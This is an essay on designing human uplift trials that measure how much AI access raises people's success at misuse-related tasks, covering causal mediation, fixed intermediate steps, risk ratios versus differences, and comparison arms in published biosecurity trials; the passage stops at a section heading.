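# Measuring how much AI helps misuse: intermediate steps and what a study should hold fixed

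## What a misuse uplift study measures, and the steps between assistance and harm

A human uplift study measures how much people's success at a task changes when they have access to an AI system. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI, then compare how many in each group succeed. In misuse studies, the task stands in for part of a harmful undertaking, often in biology, chemistry or computer security, and the participants stand in for the people who might attempt it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists such trials among the three main methods of evaluating misuse risk, along with automated tests of a model and red-teaming, in which experts play the adversary. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies about 16 such studies. All but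 one of the studies were randomised trials comparing AI access with a control group, seven dealt with worst-case misuse, and the median sample was 110 people.

The result is relative to what the comparison group used. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) compares AI with existing tools such as internet search, and NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI evaluation, refers to a "status quo". The alternative can also be a second AI system. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a written planning exercise in which ten people used the developer's new model and ten used a competitor's. The gap between those groups measures the difference between the two models, not how much either one adds to a search engine.

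### Why a test of the model alone does not settle the matter

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a model answers by itself, usually with automatic scoring. It is cheap to run and can be repeated on every new model. But it doesn't involve a human user or measure what that user could have done without the model. A model might answer nearly every question about a laboratory technique and still help a user little, either because the answers were already easy to find or because the user can't ask the right question, spot a wrong answer or do the lab work.

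A model's benchmark score can overstate or understate how well people perform with its help. *ChatBench* (2025) used 396 questions from a widely used benchmark to compare two models working alone, people working alone, and people conversing with a model. The models' accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of the people using them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices working with large language models often did worse than the models alone. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone 0.211. Subtracting a fixed amount from a benchmark score therefore does not give a measure of uplift.

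The gap between a model's benchmark scores and what people achieve with its help is wider for physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight weeks in a real laboratory, half of them with models that had done well on biology benchmarks. They found no significant difference in how many people in each group completed the core sequence of tasks. The study used models from mid-2025. Much stronger ones have appeared since and may well change the result, but their benchmark scores still wouldn't measure what people achieve in the laboratory.

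### What people mean by "uplift"

"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes three uses among prominent organisations. The research institute RAND, in *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), uses it broadly, for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. According to the guidelines, OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, define capability uplift as AI systems' ability to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. That is closer to a property of the system than to a difference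 between two groups of people.

The guidelines favor the term "treatment effect" over "uplift" because "uplift" presupposes improvement. Paskov and colleagues agree that "uplift" is a misnomer but keep it as the established label. In the sense that a trial can measure, uplift is the change in people's success at a task caused by access to an AI system, compared with a stated alternative. That change can be zero or negative. Before choosing a method, a study's designers have to state the estimand, meaning the exact quantity they want to estimate. Otherwise two teams can both report "uplift" and have measured different things.

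*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) questions whether a single yes-or-no test of uplift is worth much, and recommends well-defined measurements of success at several points along the work. Those measurements might matter because of the steps between the AI's answer and the harm.

### The steps in between

The steps toward harm are generally deciding to try, searching for information, planning, obtaining materials, hands-on work, and use. AI could help a great deal with one step and hardly at all with the next. Chan and colleagues interpret the current evidence as showing uplift mostly in digital tasks and much less in physical ones. They ask that future studies separately measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution, and recovery from failure.

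No trial covers every step from the decision to attempt misuse to the harm itself. Everyone in a trial has already agreed to attempt the task, so a trial cannot measure whether AI makes people more likely to try. Trials also have to stop before anyone causes harm. Designers often fix other steps too. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, wrote out a chain of steps for each class of weapon, gave participants a ready-made scenario that settled the opening choices, and asked for a written plan covering the rest. This is a reasonable way to make plans comparable, but the scores cannot reflect any help the AI would have given with the opening choices. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the broader point that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways nobody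 studied.

A causal graph makes the structure easier to handle. It needs four letters. T is AI access, equal to 1 for people assigned to the AI arm and 0 for the others. M is one intermediate step, for example whether a participant produces a workable plan. Y is the outcome, success or failure at the task. U is skill or motivation, which researchers measure imperfectly if they measure it at all. The arrows run from cause to effect:

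T → M → Y, T → Y, U → M, U → Y

AI access (T) affects success both through the plan and in other ways, such as advice when an experiment goes wrong. Skill affects both the plan and success. No arrow points into T because access is assigned at random.

Four terms describe the roles a variable can play in such a graph. A *mediator* is an intermediate step between a cause and an outcome. If an alarm clock gets a commuter out of bed earlier and she catches her train as a result, getting up earlier is the mediator. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables that makes them move together without one causing the other, as hot weather increases both ice cream sales and sunburn. A *collider* is a variable with two or more causes, and selecting cases by its value can create an association between those causes. Good food and a good location both help keep a restaurant open, so among restaurants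 still open after ten years, those in bad locations will tend to have better food, even if food and location were unrelated among all the restaurants that ever opened. A *moderator* changes the size of an effect without being a step on the way to it. Weather moderates an umbrella's effect on how dry its owner stays, because the umbrella helps in the rain but makes no difference on a clear day.

In the graph above, M is a mediator between T and Y. It is also a collider, since T and U both point into it, and U confounds the relation between M and Y. Most of the difficulty in studying intermediate steps comes from this combination.

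Whom AI helps most is a separate question, and the answer depends on moderators. U may be a moderator, if skilled people get more out of the same model. Hong and colleagues tested whether reasoning ability, earlier biology experience or earlier experience with language models changed the effect of AI access on one laboratory task, and found no good evidence that any of them did. This is only weak evidence that they have no effect, because testing for a moderator needs roughly four times the sample of a test for the main effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

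### What random assignment gives, and what it leaves out

Trials rest on what statisticians call the potential outcomes framework. Each participant has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result if she works with the AI, and Y(0), the result if she works without it. The effect of AI access on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because she works in one arm only. What researchers can estimate is the average over everyone in the trial,

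E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average. This is the total effect of AI access, through all steps together.

Because participants are assigned at random, both arms have about the same mix of skill levels and of every other trait, including those nobody measured. The average result in the AI arm, E[Y | T = 1], therefore estimates E[Y(1)] for the whole group, and the average result in the control arm estimates E[Y(0)]. The difference between the two averages estimates the average effect of having the AI. This holds only if the AI stays the same throughout the study and the control arm doesn't use it. Paskov and colleagues report that both conditions are hard to maintain in practice, since providers update models mid-study and control participants can often reach a chatbot on their own.

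The same reasoning applies to the intermediate step, planning. Each participant has a planning outcome with AI access, M(1), and one without it, M(0), and comparing the arms shows how access affects planning. The comparison does not show how planning affects success, because only AI access was randomized, and people who write good plans differ in other ways from people who do not.

A hypothetical example shows how badly this can mislead. Each arm of a trial has 50 skilled and 50 unskilled people. Skilled people succeed at the task 40% of the time and unskilled people 10% of the time, whether or not they have a plan. Without AI, 40 of the skilled people and 10 of the unskilled people write a workable plan. With AI, all 100 people write one.

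In the arm without AI, the 50 planners include 40 skilled people, of whom 16 succeed, and 10 unskilled people, of whom 1 succeeds, for a success rate of 34%. The 50 non-planners include 10 skilled and 40 unskilled people, with 4 successes in each group, for a rate of 16%. Planners succeed about twice as often, but only because of U. AI's true effect on success is zero, as a direct comparison of the arms shows, since each has 25 successes out of 100. An analyst who instead multiplied the 50-point rise in planning under AI by the 18-point gap in success between planners and non-planners would wrongly conclude that AI adds 9 points of success.

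Comparing only the planners makes AI seem to reduce success. Of the planners without AI, 34% succeed, compared with 25% of those with it. This is selection bias, and it arises from *conditioning* on a collider, which means adjusting for M in a model or, as here, analysing only people with a given value of M. If the researchers instead fix M by design, giving every participant the same plan, neither skill nor AI access affects who has one, so this bias does not arise. However, the trial then answers a different question from one that lets planning vary.

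The same temptation arises in real trials. Hong and colleagues checked whether people in the AI arm who used the models more heavily succeeded more often, and found no clear link. But the trial did not randomise how heavily people used the models, so neither this result nor a strong link would show what extra use does. Keen participants may write more prompts, and so may participants who are stuck. A study can also target quantities other than the total effect, such as the controlled direct effect (the effect of AI access with M set to the same value for everyone) and the natural direct and indirect effects (a split of the total into the part that bypasses M and the part that passes through it). Randomising T alone identifies none of these.

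### Differences and ratios

Once a trial has a success rate for each arm, there are two common ways to compare them. The risk difference is the rate with AI minus the rate without it. The risk ratio is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it. ("Risk" is a term inherited from medicine and here just means the probability of success.)

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The risk difference is −1.4 percentage points and the risk ratio is 0.79. The success rate was therefore about a fifth lower with AI, but the groups differed by only one successful person. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about as compatible with a large reduction as with a doubling. For one of the component tasks, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with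 AI and 55.3% without, a difference of 13.5 percentage points and a ratio of 1.25. This ratio is about as far from 1 as the ratio for the core sequence, in the opposite direction, but the difference in percentage points is nearly ten times as large.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If p is the success rate without AI, then

risk difference = p × (risk ratio − 1),

so when p is tiny even an alarming ratio amounts to few extra successes. To take invented figures, a tripling from 1 in 1,000 adds two successes per thousand attempts, while a tripling from 30% adds 600. At the common end there is a ceiling: from a starting rate of 60%, no ratio can exceed 1.67, however good the AI.

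This matters more than usual for misuse, because the outcomes of most concern are rare and a single success may do great harm. The number of additional successes is the risk difference multiplied by the number of attempts, and it can't be calculated from a ratio alone. A small ratio isn't always reassuring, either. Chan and colleagues note that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

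People often mistake a third measure, the odds ratio, for the risk ratio. The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures, and the odds ratio is the odds in one arm divided by the odds in the other. It is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but moves further from 1 than the risk ratio does as success becomes common. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, but the interval they give is for an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, which is a risk ratio of roughly 3.4 and a difference of about 12 points. Chan and colleagues repeat the 4.16 as a multiple of accuracy and omit the two rates that would let a reader notice the discrepancy.

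## Choosing which effect to estimate

Some tasks need materials that participants may fail to obtain. The designers of a trial can leave participants to obtain the materials themselves, in which case AI access may change how many succeed, or they can supply the materials to everyone. They can also ask, hypothetically, how much the AI would help if it did not change who obtained the materials. Each choice defines a different effect, and the effects can differ tenfold in size for the same people using the same AI.

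### Four effects and their formulas

T, M and Y keep their meaning, with M now equal to 1 for a participant who obtains the materials and 0 for one who does not. Y(t, m) is a participant's result if researchers set her AI access to t and the step to m. For instance, Y(1, 0) is her result with the AI and without the materials. M(1) and M(0) are the values the step would take with and without AI access if researchers did not set it. Y(1) therefore equals Y(1, M(1)), because a participant who is given the AI and otherwise left alone works with whatever materials she obtains with its help.

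The total effect leaves the step free in both arms:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The controlled direct effect sets the step to the same value m for everyone:

E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

Each value of m has its own controlled effect. The effect when everybody is supplied (m = 1) can be very different from the effect when everybody is blocked (m = 0).

The natural direct effect gives each person the AI but leaves her with the materials she would have had without it:

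E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The natural indirect effect keeps the AI in place throughout and changes only the materials, from what she would have had without the AI to what she obtains with it:

E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The two natural effects add up to the total effect, since the term E[Y(1, M(0))] cancels. The controlled direct effects have no matching indirect effect that would bring them up to the total. Researchers can block the route through materials by holding materials constant, but there is nothing they can hold constant to block only the direct route.

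These distinctions come from epidemiology and computer science. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate an exposure's direct effects on disease from its effects through an intermediate variable. They introduced the natural direct effect, calling it the "pure" direct effect, according to Robins and Richardson (2010) in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave formulas for the natural effects and explained how they differ from the controlled effect. For the controlled effect, the researcher sets the level of the intermediate step, whereas for the natural effect each person keeps the level she would have had anyway.

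Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if he also gets a certain drug, which works on him only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on him, because he would take no aspirin without the drug, and if his aspirin is held at that level, the drug does nothing. But the drug does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor gives him aspirin whether or not he gets the drug. Someone who could obtain materials only with an AI's help is in much the same position.

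### The materials example

In a hypothetical example, 20% of people obtain the materials without the AI and 50% obtain them with it. Among people who have materials, 20% succeed at the rest of the task without the AI and 24% succeed with it. Nobody succeeds without materials. There is no confounding between obtaining materials and succeeding at the task, because people who would obtain materials are on average no more skilled than people who would not. People who get materials from the researchers therefore do as well as people who find their own.

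Suppose a trial has 1,000 people in each arm and does not fix whether they obtain materials. In the control arm, 200 people obtain materials and 40 of them succeed. In the AI arm, 500 obtain materials and 120 of them succeed. The total effect is 12% − 4% = 8 percentage points, and the risk ratio is 3.0.

Now suppose the researchers supply materials to all 2,000 people, and 200 succeed in the control arm and 240 in the AI arm. The controlled direct effect with materials supplied is 24% − 20% = 4 percentage points, and the ratio is 1.2. If the researchers instead withhold materials from everyone, nobody succeeds in either arm and the controlled direct effect is zero.

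To estimate the natural direct effect, suppose 1,000 people have the AI, but only the 200 who would have obtained materials without it have them. At a success rate of 24%, 48 people succeed, compared with 40 without the AI, so the effect is 0.8 percentage points across all 1,000 people. The natural indirect effect is the change from raising the number of people with materials from 200 to 500 while everyone still has the AI. This increases successes from 48 to 120, or 7.2 percentage points.

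Pearl shows that when nothing confounds the step, the natural direct effect is an average of the controlled effects, weighted by how common each value of the step is without the AI. Here that gives 20% × 4 points + 80% × 0 points = 0.8 points. This effect is small mainly because 80% of people have no materials to use the AI's advice on.

Pearl defines the indirect effect slightly differently from the previous section. He withholds the treatment and gives each person the level of the intermediate step that they would have had with it: E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]. In the example, 500 people would then have materials and no AI, 100 of them would succeed, and the effect would be 10% − 4% = 6.0 points. Adding the natural direct effect gives 6.8, which is 1.2 points short of the total. The shortfall comes from the 300 people who have materials only because of the AI. The AI also raises their success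 rate afterwards by 4 points, which gives 12 extra successes (300 × 4%) that depend on both kinds of help. Pearl's formula leaves out these 12 successes, which the previous section's formula includes. Two analysts could therefore report, from the same data, that 90% or 75% of the uplift passes through materials, and both would be right by their own definition, so a protocol has to state the formula as well as the name.

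### How fixing a step can mislead

In the materials example, a study that supplied materials and reported a ratio of 1.2 would miss most of what the AI contributes. The total ratio is a product:

3.0 = 2.5 × 1.2

The AI multiplies the share of people who obtain materials by 2.5 (from 20% to 50%) and their chance of then succeeding by 1.2. A trial that supplies the materials leaves out the factor of 2.5. The two factors can be multiplied only because nobody succeeds without materials and nothing affects both whether people obtain them and whether they then succeed. If more skilled people were also more likely to find materials, the success rate in a trial that supplied everyone would be the wrong one to multiply by.

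Holding the step fixed can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose one invented figure is changed, so that the AI lowers the success rate among people with materials from 20% to 16%, perhaps because it gives bad advice at the bench. A trial that supplied the materials would find a drop of 4 percentage points. If participants had to obtain the materials themselves, 8% would succeed with the AI (50% × 16%) and 4% without it (20% × 20%), an increase of 4 points.

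The opposite error is to take an effect among people whom the researchers placed at a step and treat it as the effect on everyone who starts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that only 1% of people in either arm would ever reach a certain step, because an earlier obstacle stops the rest and the AI doesn't help with it. Researchers place all their participants at the later step and find that 24% succeed with the AI and 20% without it. The 4-point gain is real but applies only to the 1% who would reach that step, so the AI's overall effect is 1% × 4 points = 0.04 points, or four more successes per 10,000 attempts.

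The ratio is unchanged in that case, because 0.24% divided by 0.20% is still 1.2. If the AI has no effect on whether people reach a step, and reaching it is unrelated to skill, a ratio measured beyond the step also holds for the whole path, but a difference in percentage points has to be multiplied by the share of people who reach the step. If the AI does affect who reaches the step, neither figure can be applied to the whole path this way. A trial that fixes the step doesn't observe who would have reached it, so evidence about which situation holds has to come from another source.

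### Matching the effect to the decision

None of these effects is the correct one in general. They suit different decisions, as the invented figures show.

| Effect | Success without and with the change | Difference | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 4% → 12% | 8 points | Whether to release the model |
| Controlled direct, materials supplied | 20% → 24% | 4 points | How to deal with people who already have materials |
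| Controlled direct, materials blocked | 0% → 0% | 0 points | Whether to rely on a complete block on materials |
| Natural direct | 4% → 4.8% | 0.8 points | Whether to release a version that gives no help with obtaining materials |
| Natural indirect | 4.8% → 12% | 7.2 points | How much uplift that restriction would remove |

Someone deciding whether to release a model, or whether it crosses a developer's threshold for added risk, needs the total effect, since release would reach people as they are, including those who would otherwise have given up for lack of materials. Pearl also chooses the effect according to the question, using the example of a drug whose patients may take aspirin. The total effect shows whether the drug benefits a population in which patients decide for themselves whether to take aspirin. Deciding whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment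 requires knowing the drug's effect both with and without it.

However, a total effect covers only the steps after the point where a trial begins. If participants start in a stocked laboratory and do everything from then on by themselves, the result is a total effect for the steps inside the laboratory, but a controlled effect for the whole path from intention to harm, because the trial sets laboratory access to "yes" for everyone. If a report uses "total effect" without stating where the path starts, readers may assume that the study covered a longer path than it did.

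A threat model is an explicit account of who might attempt the harm and with what resources. The controlled effect with materials supplied suits a threat model in which the actors already have the materials they need, such as laboratory staff. But such people usually have training too. A trial that gives materials to novices measures the AI's effect on people who have materials but little training, a combination that may be rare outside trials. If the concern is insiders, participants should have insiders' skills as well as their materials.

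The controlled effect with materials absent is the one to estimate when the question is whether blocking materials would neutralise the AI's help. Robins and Greenland showed that this question can be easier to answer than how much of the total effect is direct and how much is indirect. When the exposure and the intermediate step interact, even a trial that randomises both the exposure and a block on the step does not generally separate the two effects, but it can still estimate what fraction of the harm due to the exposure would be prevented by controlling the step. The materials example has such an interaction, because the AI adds 4 points for people with materials and nothing for people without. A complete block on materials would therefore prevent 100% of the harm due to the AI, although the natural indirect effect is only 90% of the total. The remaining 0.8 points come from people who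 would have had materials without the AI and do better with it, and the block would remove that gain too.

An imperfect block on materials can leave some of the AI's uplift in place. If the block halved everyone's chance of obtaining materials, to 10% without the AI and 25% with it, success rates would be 2% and 6%. The AI would still triple the success rate, but it would add 4 percentage points instead of 8. If the block worked less well against people with AI access, more of the uplift would remain. So a controlled effect of zero with materials absent is weak evidence about a policy that only makes materials harder to get.

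The natural effects are useful for predicting the result of a change to the AI itself. Suppose a developer could stop its model from helping people obtain materials and change nothing else. People who can find materials on their own would still find them, and the model would still help them afterwards. The remaining uplift is the natural direct effect, 0.8 points. Pearl gives the similar example of a manufacturer who wants to stop a drug from causing headaches and needs to know whether it would still work. Patients would still take aspirin for other reasons, in varying amounts, so an experiment that gave everyone the same dose of aspirin would not answer the manufacturer's question. If the model instead helped people obtain materials but not with the later work, the remaining uplift would be 6.0 points, which is the indirect effect as Pearl defines it.

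Natural effects are hard to estimate because they refer to what the same person would do both with and without the AI. Robins and Richardson point out that, without further assumptions, no randomised experiment on the exposure, the intermediate step and the outcome corresponds to the natural direct effect. Rubinstein, Branson and Kennedy (2023), in *Heterogeneous interventional effects with multiple mediators*, write that natural effects come closest to the idea of a mechanism, but that even a randomised experiment can't enforce the assumptions needed to estimate them. However, Robins and Richardson find extra variables that Pearl left implicit in his own scenarios. Once those are in the graph, the natural direct effect becomes a comparison between treatments that somebody could in principle assign. A restricted version of the model would be one such treatment. If a developer can build it,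 a trial could randomise people to it, but the result would equal the natural direct effect only if the restriction changed nothing but the help with materials.

### When to hold a step fixed

Sometimes researchers have no choice about which effect to estimate. They can't ask volunteers to acquire dangerous or controlled materials, and a study that tempted volunteers to try would be unethical even if it were legal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* puts safety first among its requirements for a laboratory task, ahead of realism, and says that no likely mistake by a beginner should produce anything hazardous. In practice, researchers therefore supply harmless substitutes. Time is also a constraint, since the paper estimates that preparing, running and interpreting such a study could take weeks to months even with everything provided.

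Fixing a step can also isolate what researchers want to study. That pilot, with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, supplied every component because its subject was hands-on skill. If participants had also had to find the components, a failure might have meant either poor technique or a missing item. The researchers recommend going further by dividing the work into segments that each participant attempts even after failing the one before. In their pilot, only four of the ten people reached the third day's work on the first attempt, one from the control group and three from the AI group, and all four passed. Three more reached it on a second attempt and passed. The remaining three never reached it, so it is unknown how they would have done or whether the AI would have helped them. Giving everyone a working sample at the start of the third day would have provided that information,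 but the effect measured for that day's work would then have been a controlled effect.

Statistical precision is often the deciding argument for or against fixing a step. A standard approximation gives the sample a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If people are placed at a step where 20% succeed without the AI and 24% with it, the trial needs about 1,700 people per arm. If only 1% of people reach that step by themselves, a trial that didn't place them there would need about 215,000 per arm, which is impractical. In the materials example, however, supplying the materials increases the sample needed. With that step left free, the success rates are 4% and 12%, and about 180 people per arm would be enough. Fixing a step reduces the sample needed when few people reach it and the AI does little to change that. When the AI helps mainly by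 getting people past the step, fixing it removes the largest part of the effect that the trial could have detected.

Supplying what participants need also does not guarantee enough successes to analyse. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group would complete the core sequence, but only 6.6% did.

Fixing a step may also give a result that holds in more places. Pearl borrows an example about a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also encourages clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so its total effect on clotting depends on how likely the women taking it were to become pregnant, which varies with marital status, among other things. The pill's direct effect is biological, so it is more likely to be the same everywhere. Similarly, the total effect of AI access depends on how hard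 materials are to obtain, which differs between countries and changes over time. In the invented example, if tighter controls cut the shares of people obtaining materials to a quarter of their original values, 5% and 12.5%, the total effect would fall from 8 points to 2, while the effect with materials supplied would stay at 4. This is a good reason to report the controlled effect, but a weaker reason to report only that, since anyone estimating the danger in a particular country would still need to know how AI access changes the chance of obtaining materials there.

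The case against holding a step fixed is that the AI may help most at that step. Paskov and colleagues say that a study's validity is at risk if its outcome measures cover only some of the pathways relevant to the decision. The existing trials give some reason to take this concern seriously. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit at the computer, but it had no clear counterpart in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The trials differed in tasks, participants and conditions, so one result can't be subtracted from the other. Still, they make it risky to assume that an effect measured at the bench is a good proxy for the effect on finding information and planning, or the other way round.

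The level at which researchers fix a step also matters. Pearl warns that when the treatment's effect depends on the intermediate variable, researchers should fix that variable at a value that represents the policy under study. The Los Alamos researchers make the same point about equipment. If the threat model concerns a lone amateur, a trial that relies on expensive software or high-end computing does not represent it. Studies can also supply materials in different ways. Hong and colleagues had participants choose what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items, so the trial could detect any help the AI gave with choosing materials, but not with acquiring them.

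On balance, holding a step fixed is right when the decision concerns people who are already past that step, or when good evidence from elsewhere shows that the AI doesn't affect who gets past it. If law or safety requires holding the step fixed, the design may still be the best one available, but that requirement isn't evidence that the AI gives little help with the step.

### What a study with a fixed step may claim

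Hong and colleagues say that their trial excluded acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and that it split the work into separate tasks which participants never joined into one continuous project. They conclude that the results concern discrete laboratory skills, and that readers shouldn't infer that the participants could have set up a working laboratory or completed a whole project alone. Because the trial left out acquisition and setup, it also can't show that AI adds little to the whole undertaking.

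*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for a properly limited claim. It names the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the human outcome, the comparison condition and the study period, and then the scope beyond which more evidence is necessary. The template has no separate place for steps that the researchers held fixed, so they have to go into the description of the task and again into the scope. For the invented materials example, leaving aside the confidence interval, the claim might read:

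"We supplied all materials to adults without laboratory training. Assigning them AI access raised the task completion rate over eight weeks to 24%, from 20% with internet access alone. We did not measure whether AI access changes how many people obtain materials, so this result does not estimate the effect of AI access on people who start without them."

A study that says this has estimated a definite effect. But if a summary shortens the result to "AI raised success by a fifth", readers will take it for the total effect, which in this example was a tripling. The guidelines describe a well-identified effect on a badly chosen outcome as a credible answer to the wrong question, and the same is true of a controlled effect reported as a total one. Randomisation makes the estimate of 4 points unbiased and a larger sample would make it more precise, but neither makes it an estimate of the total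 effect.

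## Deciding what both groups are given

Supplying materials is only one of the ways in which a trial fixes a step before anyone analyses any data. Researchers also decide whether participants may search the internet, whether they work alone, how long they have, and whether the model may refuse to answer. If c stands for the whole package of conditions, a randomised trial estimates

E[Y(1, c) − Y(0, c)],

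the average effect of AI access under those conditions.

As with materials, the AI can't help people get what both groups already have. If the researchers forbid both groups from using something, the AI can no longer help people use it, although the AI may become more useful as a substitute for it. If they give the AI group something extra, such as a training course, the study measures the combined effect of the AI and the course.

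### Internet access, and the AI inside search engines

The best-known misuse trials let both groups use the internet, so a model that only repeats what a search would have found shows little or no uplift. These trials can still detect whether a model helps users choose between sources, understand them and apply them to their own problem.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each person wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage from forming an idea to release. Graders who could not see whether the writer had access to GPT-4 scored each answer on a 10-point scale.

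Experts given GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. Among students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, though OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant as the only test. People with the model visited fewer web pages per question, so it partly replaced searching, and a small share of them never used it. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering GPT-4 to people who could already search, which is smaller than the effect of everything GPT-4 told them.

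OpenAI's researchers found more dangerous material online than they had expected and concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck than information. If so, the trial focused on a step for which the control group already had most of what it needed.

"Internet access" has also become ambiguous, because search engines now include AI-generated answers. OpenAI told control participants that it would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including the AI features of search engines. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries. If participants obey them, these rules keep AI out of the control group, but the group then no longer uses the internet as most people do. If the researchers allow the summaries, the trial measures what a chatbot adds to a search engine that already contains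 some AI. Either choice can be reasonable, but readers can't tell which one the researchers made if the report says only "internet access".

Other restrictions on sources may affect the two groups unequally. In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams write attack plans and barred all of them from using print materials or sources in languages other than English. But a language model may have learned from such sources, which could give the AI teams indirect access to material that the internet-only teams couldn't use.

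### Marginal risk

A model's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues used the term in 2024 to discuss how much risk openly released models add beyond that of closed models and older technology. OpenAI built its trial on the same principle, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for comparing AI with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet.

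The easiest alternative to access may now be another AI. In an invented example, 2% of people succeed at a task with no outside help, 10% with the internet, 18% with the internet and a model anyone can already download, and 20% with the internet and a new model.

| Comparison for the new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 18 points | 10 |
| Internet | 10 points | 2 |
| Internet and existing model | 2 points | 1.1 |

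The last row is the relevant one for deciding whether to release the new model, provided that the existing model will stay available and that the people of concern would use it. Continued availability is a safe assumption if the existing model's weights are already public, since nobody can recall them, but less safe if its developer could withdraw or restrict it. The comparison with the internet is better for deciding how much to spend on defences against AI-assisted misuse in general. A comparison with nothing is seldom useful, because anyone who can reach the model can usually reach a search engine too. People implicitly make that comparison whenever they treat a model's ability to answer a dangerous question as a measure of added risk.

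Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large cumulative increase. If four releases in a row each raise the success rate by a fifth, a rate of 10% becomes almost 21%, although each comparison shows only a modest increase. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. A study can avoid it by keeping a fixed reference point as well as a current one, which may require an extra arm.

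Anthropic's trials show how much the choice of comparison matters. The system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, describes a trial in which groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. Graders from Deloitte, a consultancy, marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reports these as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times over the control group.

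Opus 4's ratio would have been only 1.5 with Sonnet 4 as the comparison. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 over the internet in the previous round of testing, after Deloitte updated its rubric. If the control groups in the two rounds were alike, Opus 4's ratio to Sonnet 3.7 was about 1.65.

The control group's score also determined which results were possible. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4, so no model could have reached the upper threshold. The card gives a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, but if that means the difference between the scores, no model could have reached that either, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. Opus 4 was only just under the lower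 threshold. If the control group had averaged 22%, which a slightly worse set of search tools might have caused, the ratio would have been 2.86. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for its stricter safeguards, which seems right with groups this small.

These percentages are scores for plans, so 63% is not the share of people who succeeded. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and both groups would have scored zero if the study had counted only plans without them.

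Anthropic has continued to run such trials. Second-hand notes headed *Section 2*, on the system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describe a virology uplift trial in which participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The notes also give average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview", but that label may refer to the model working alone, in which case the difference isn't human uplift.

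### Training in the use of AI

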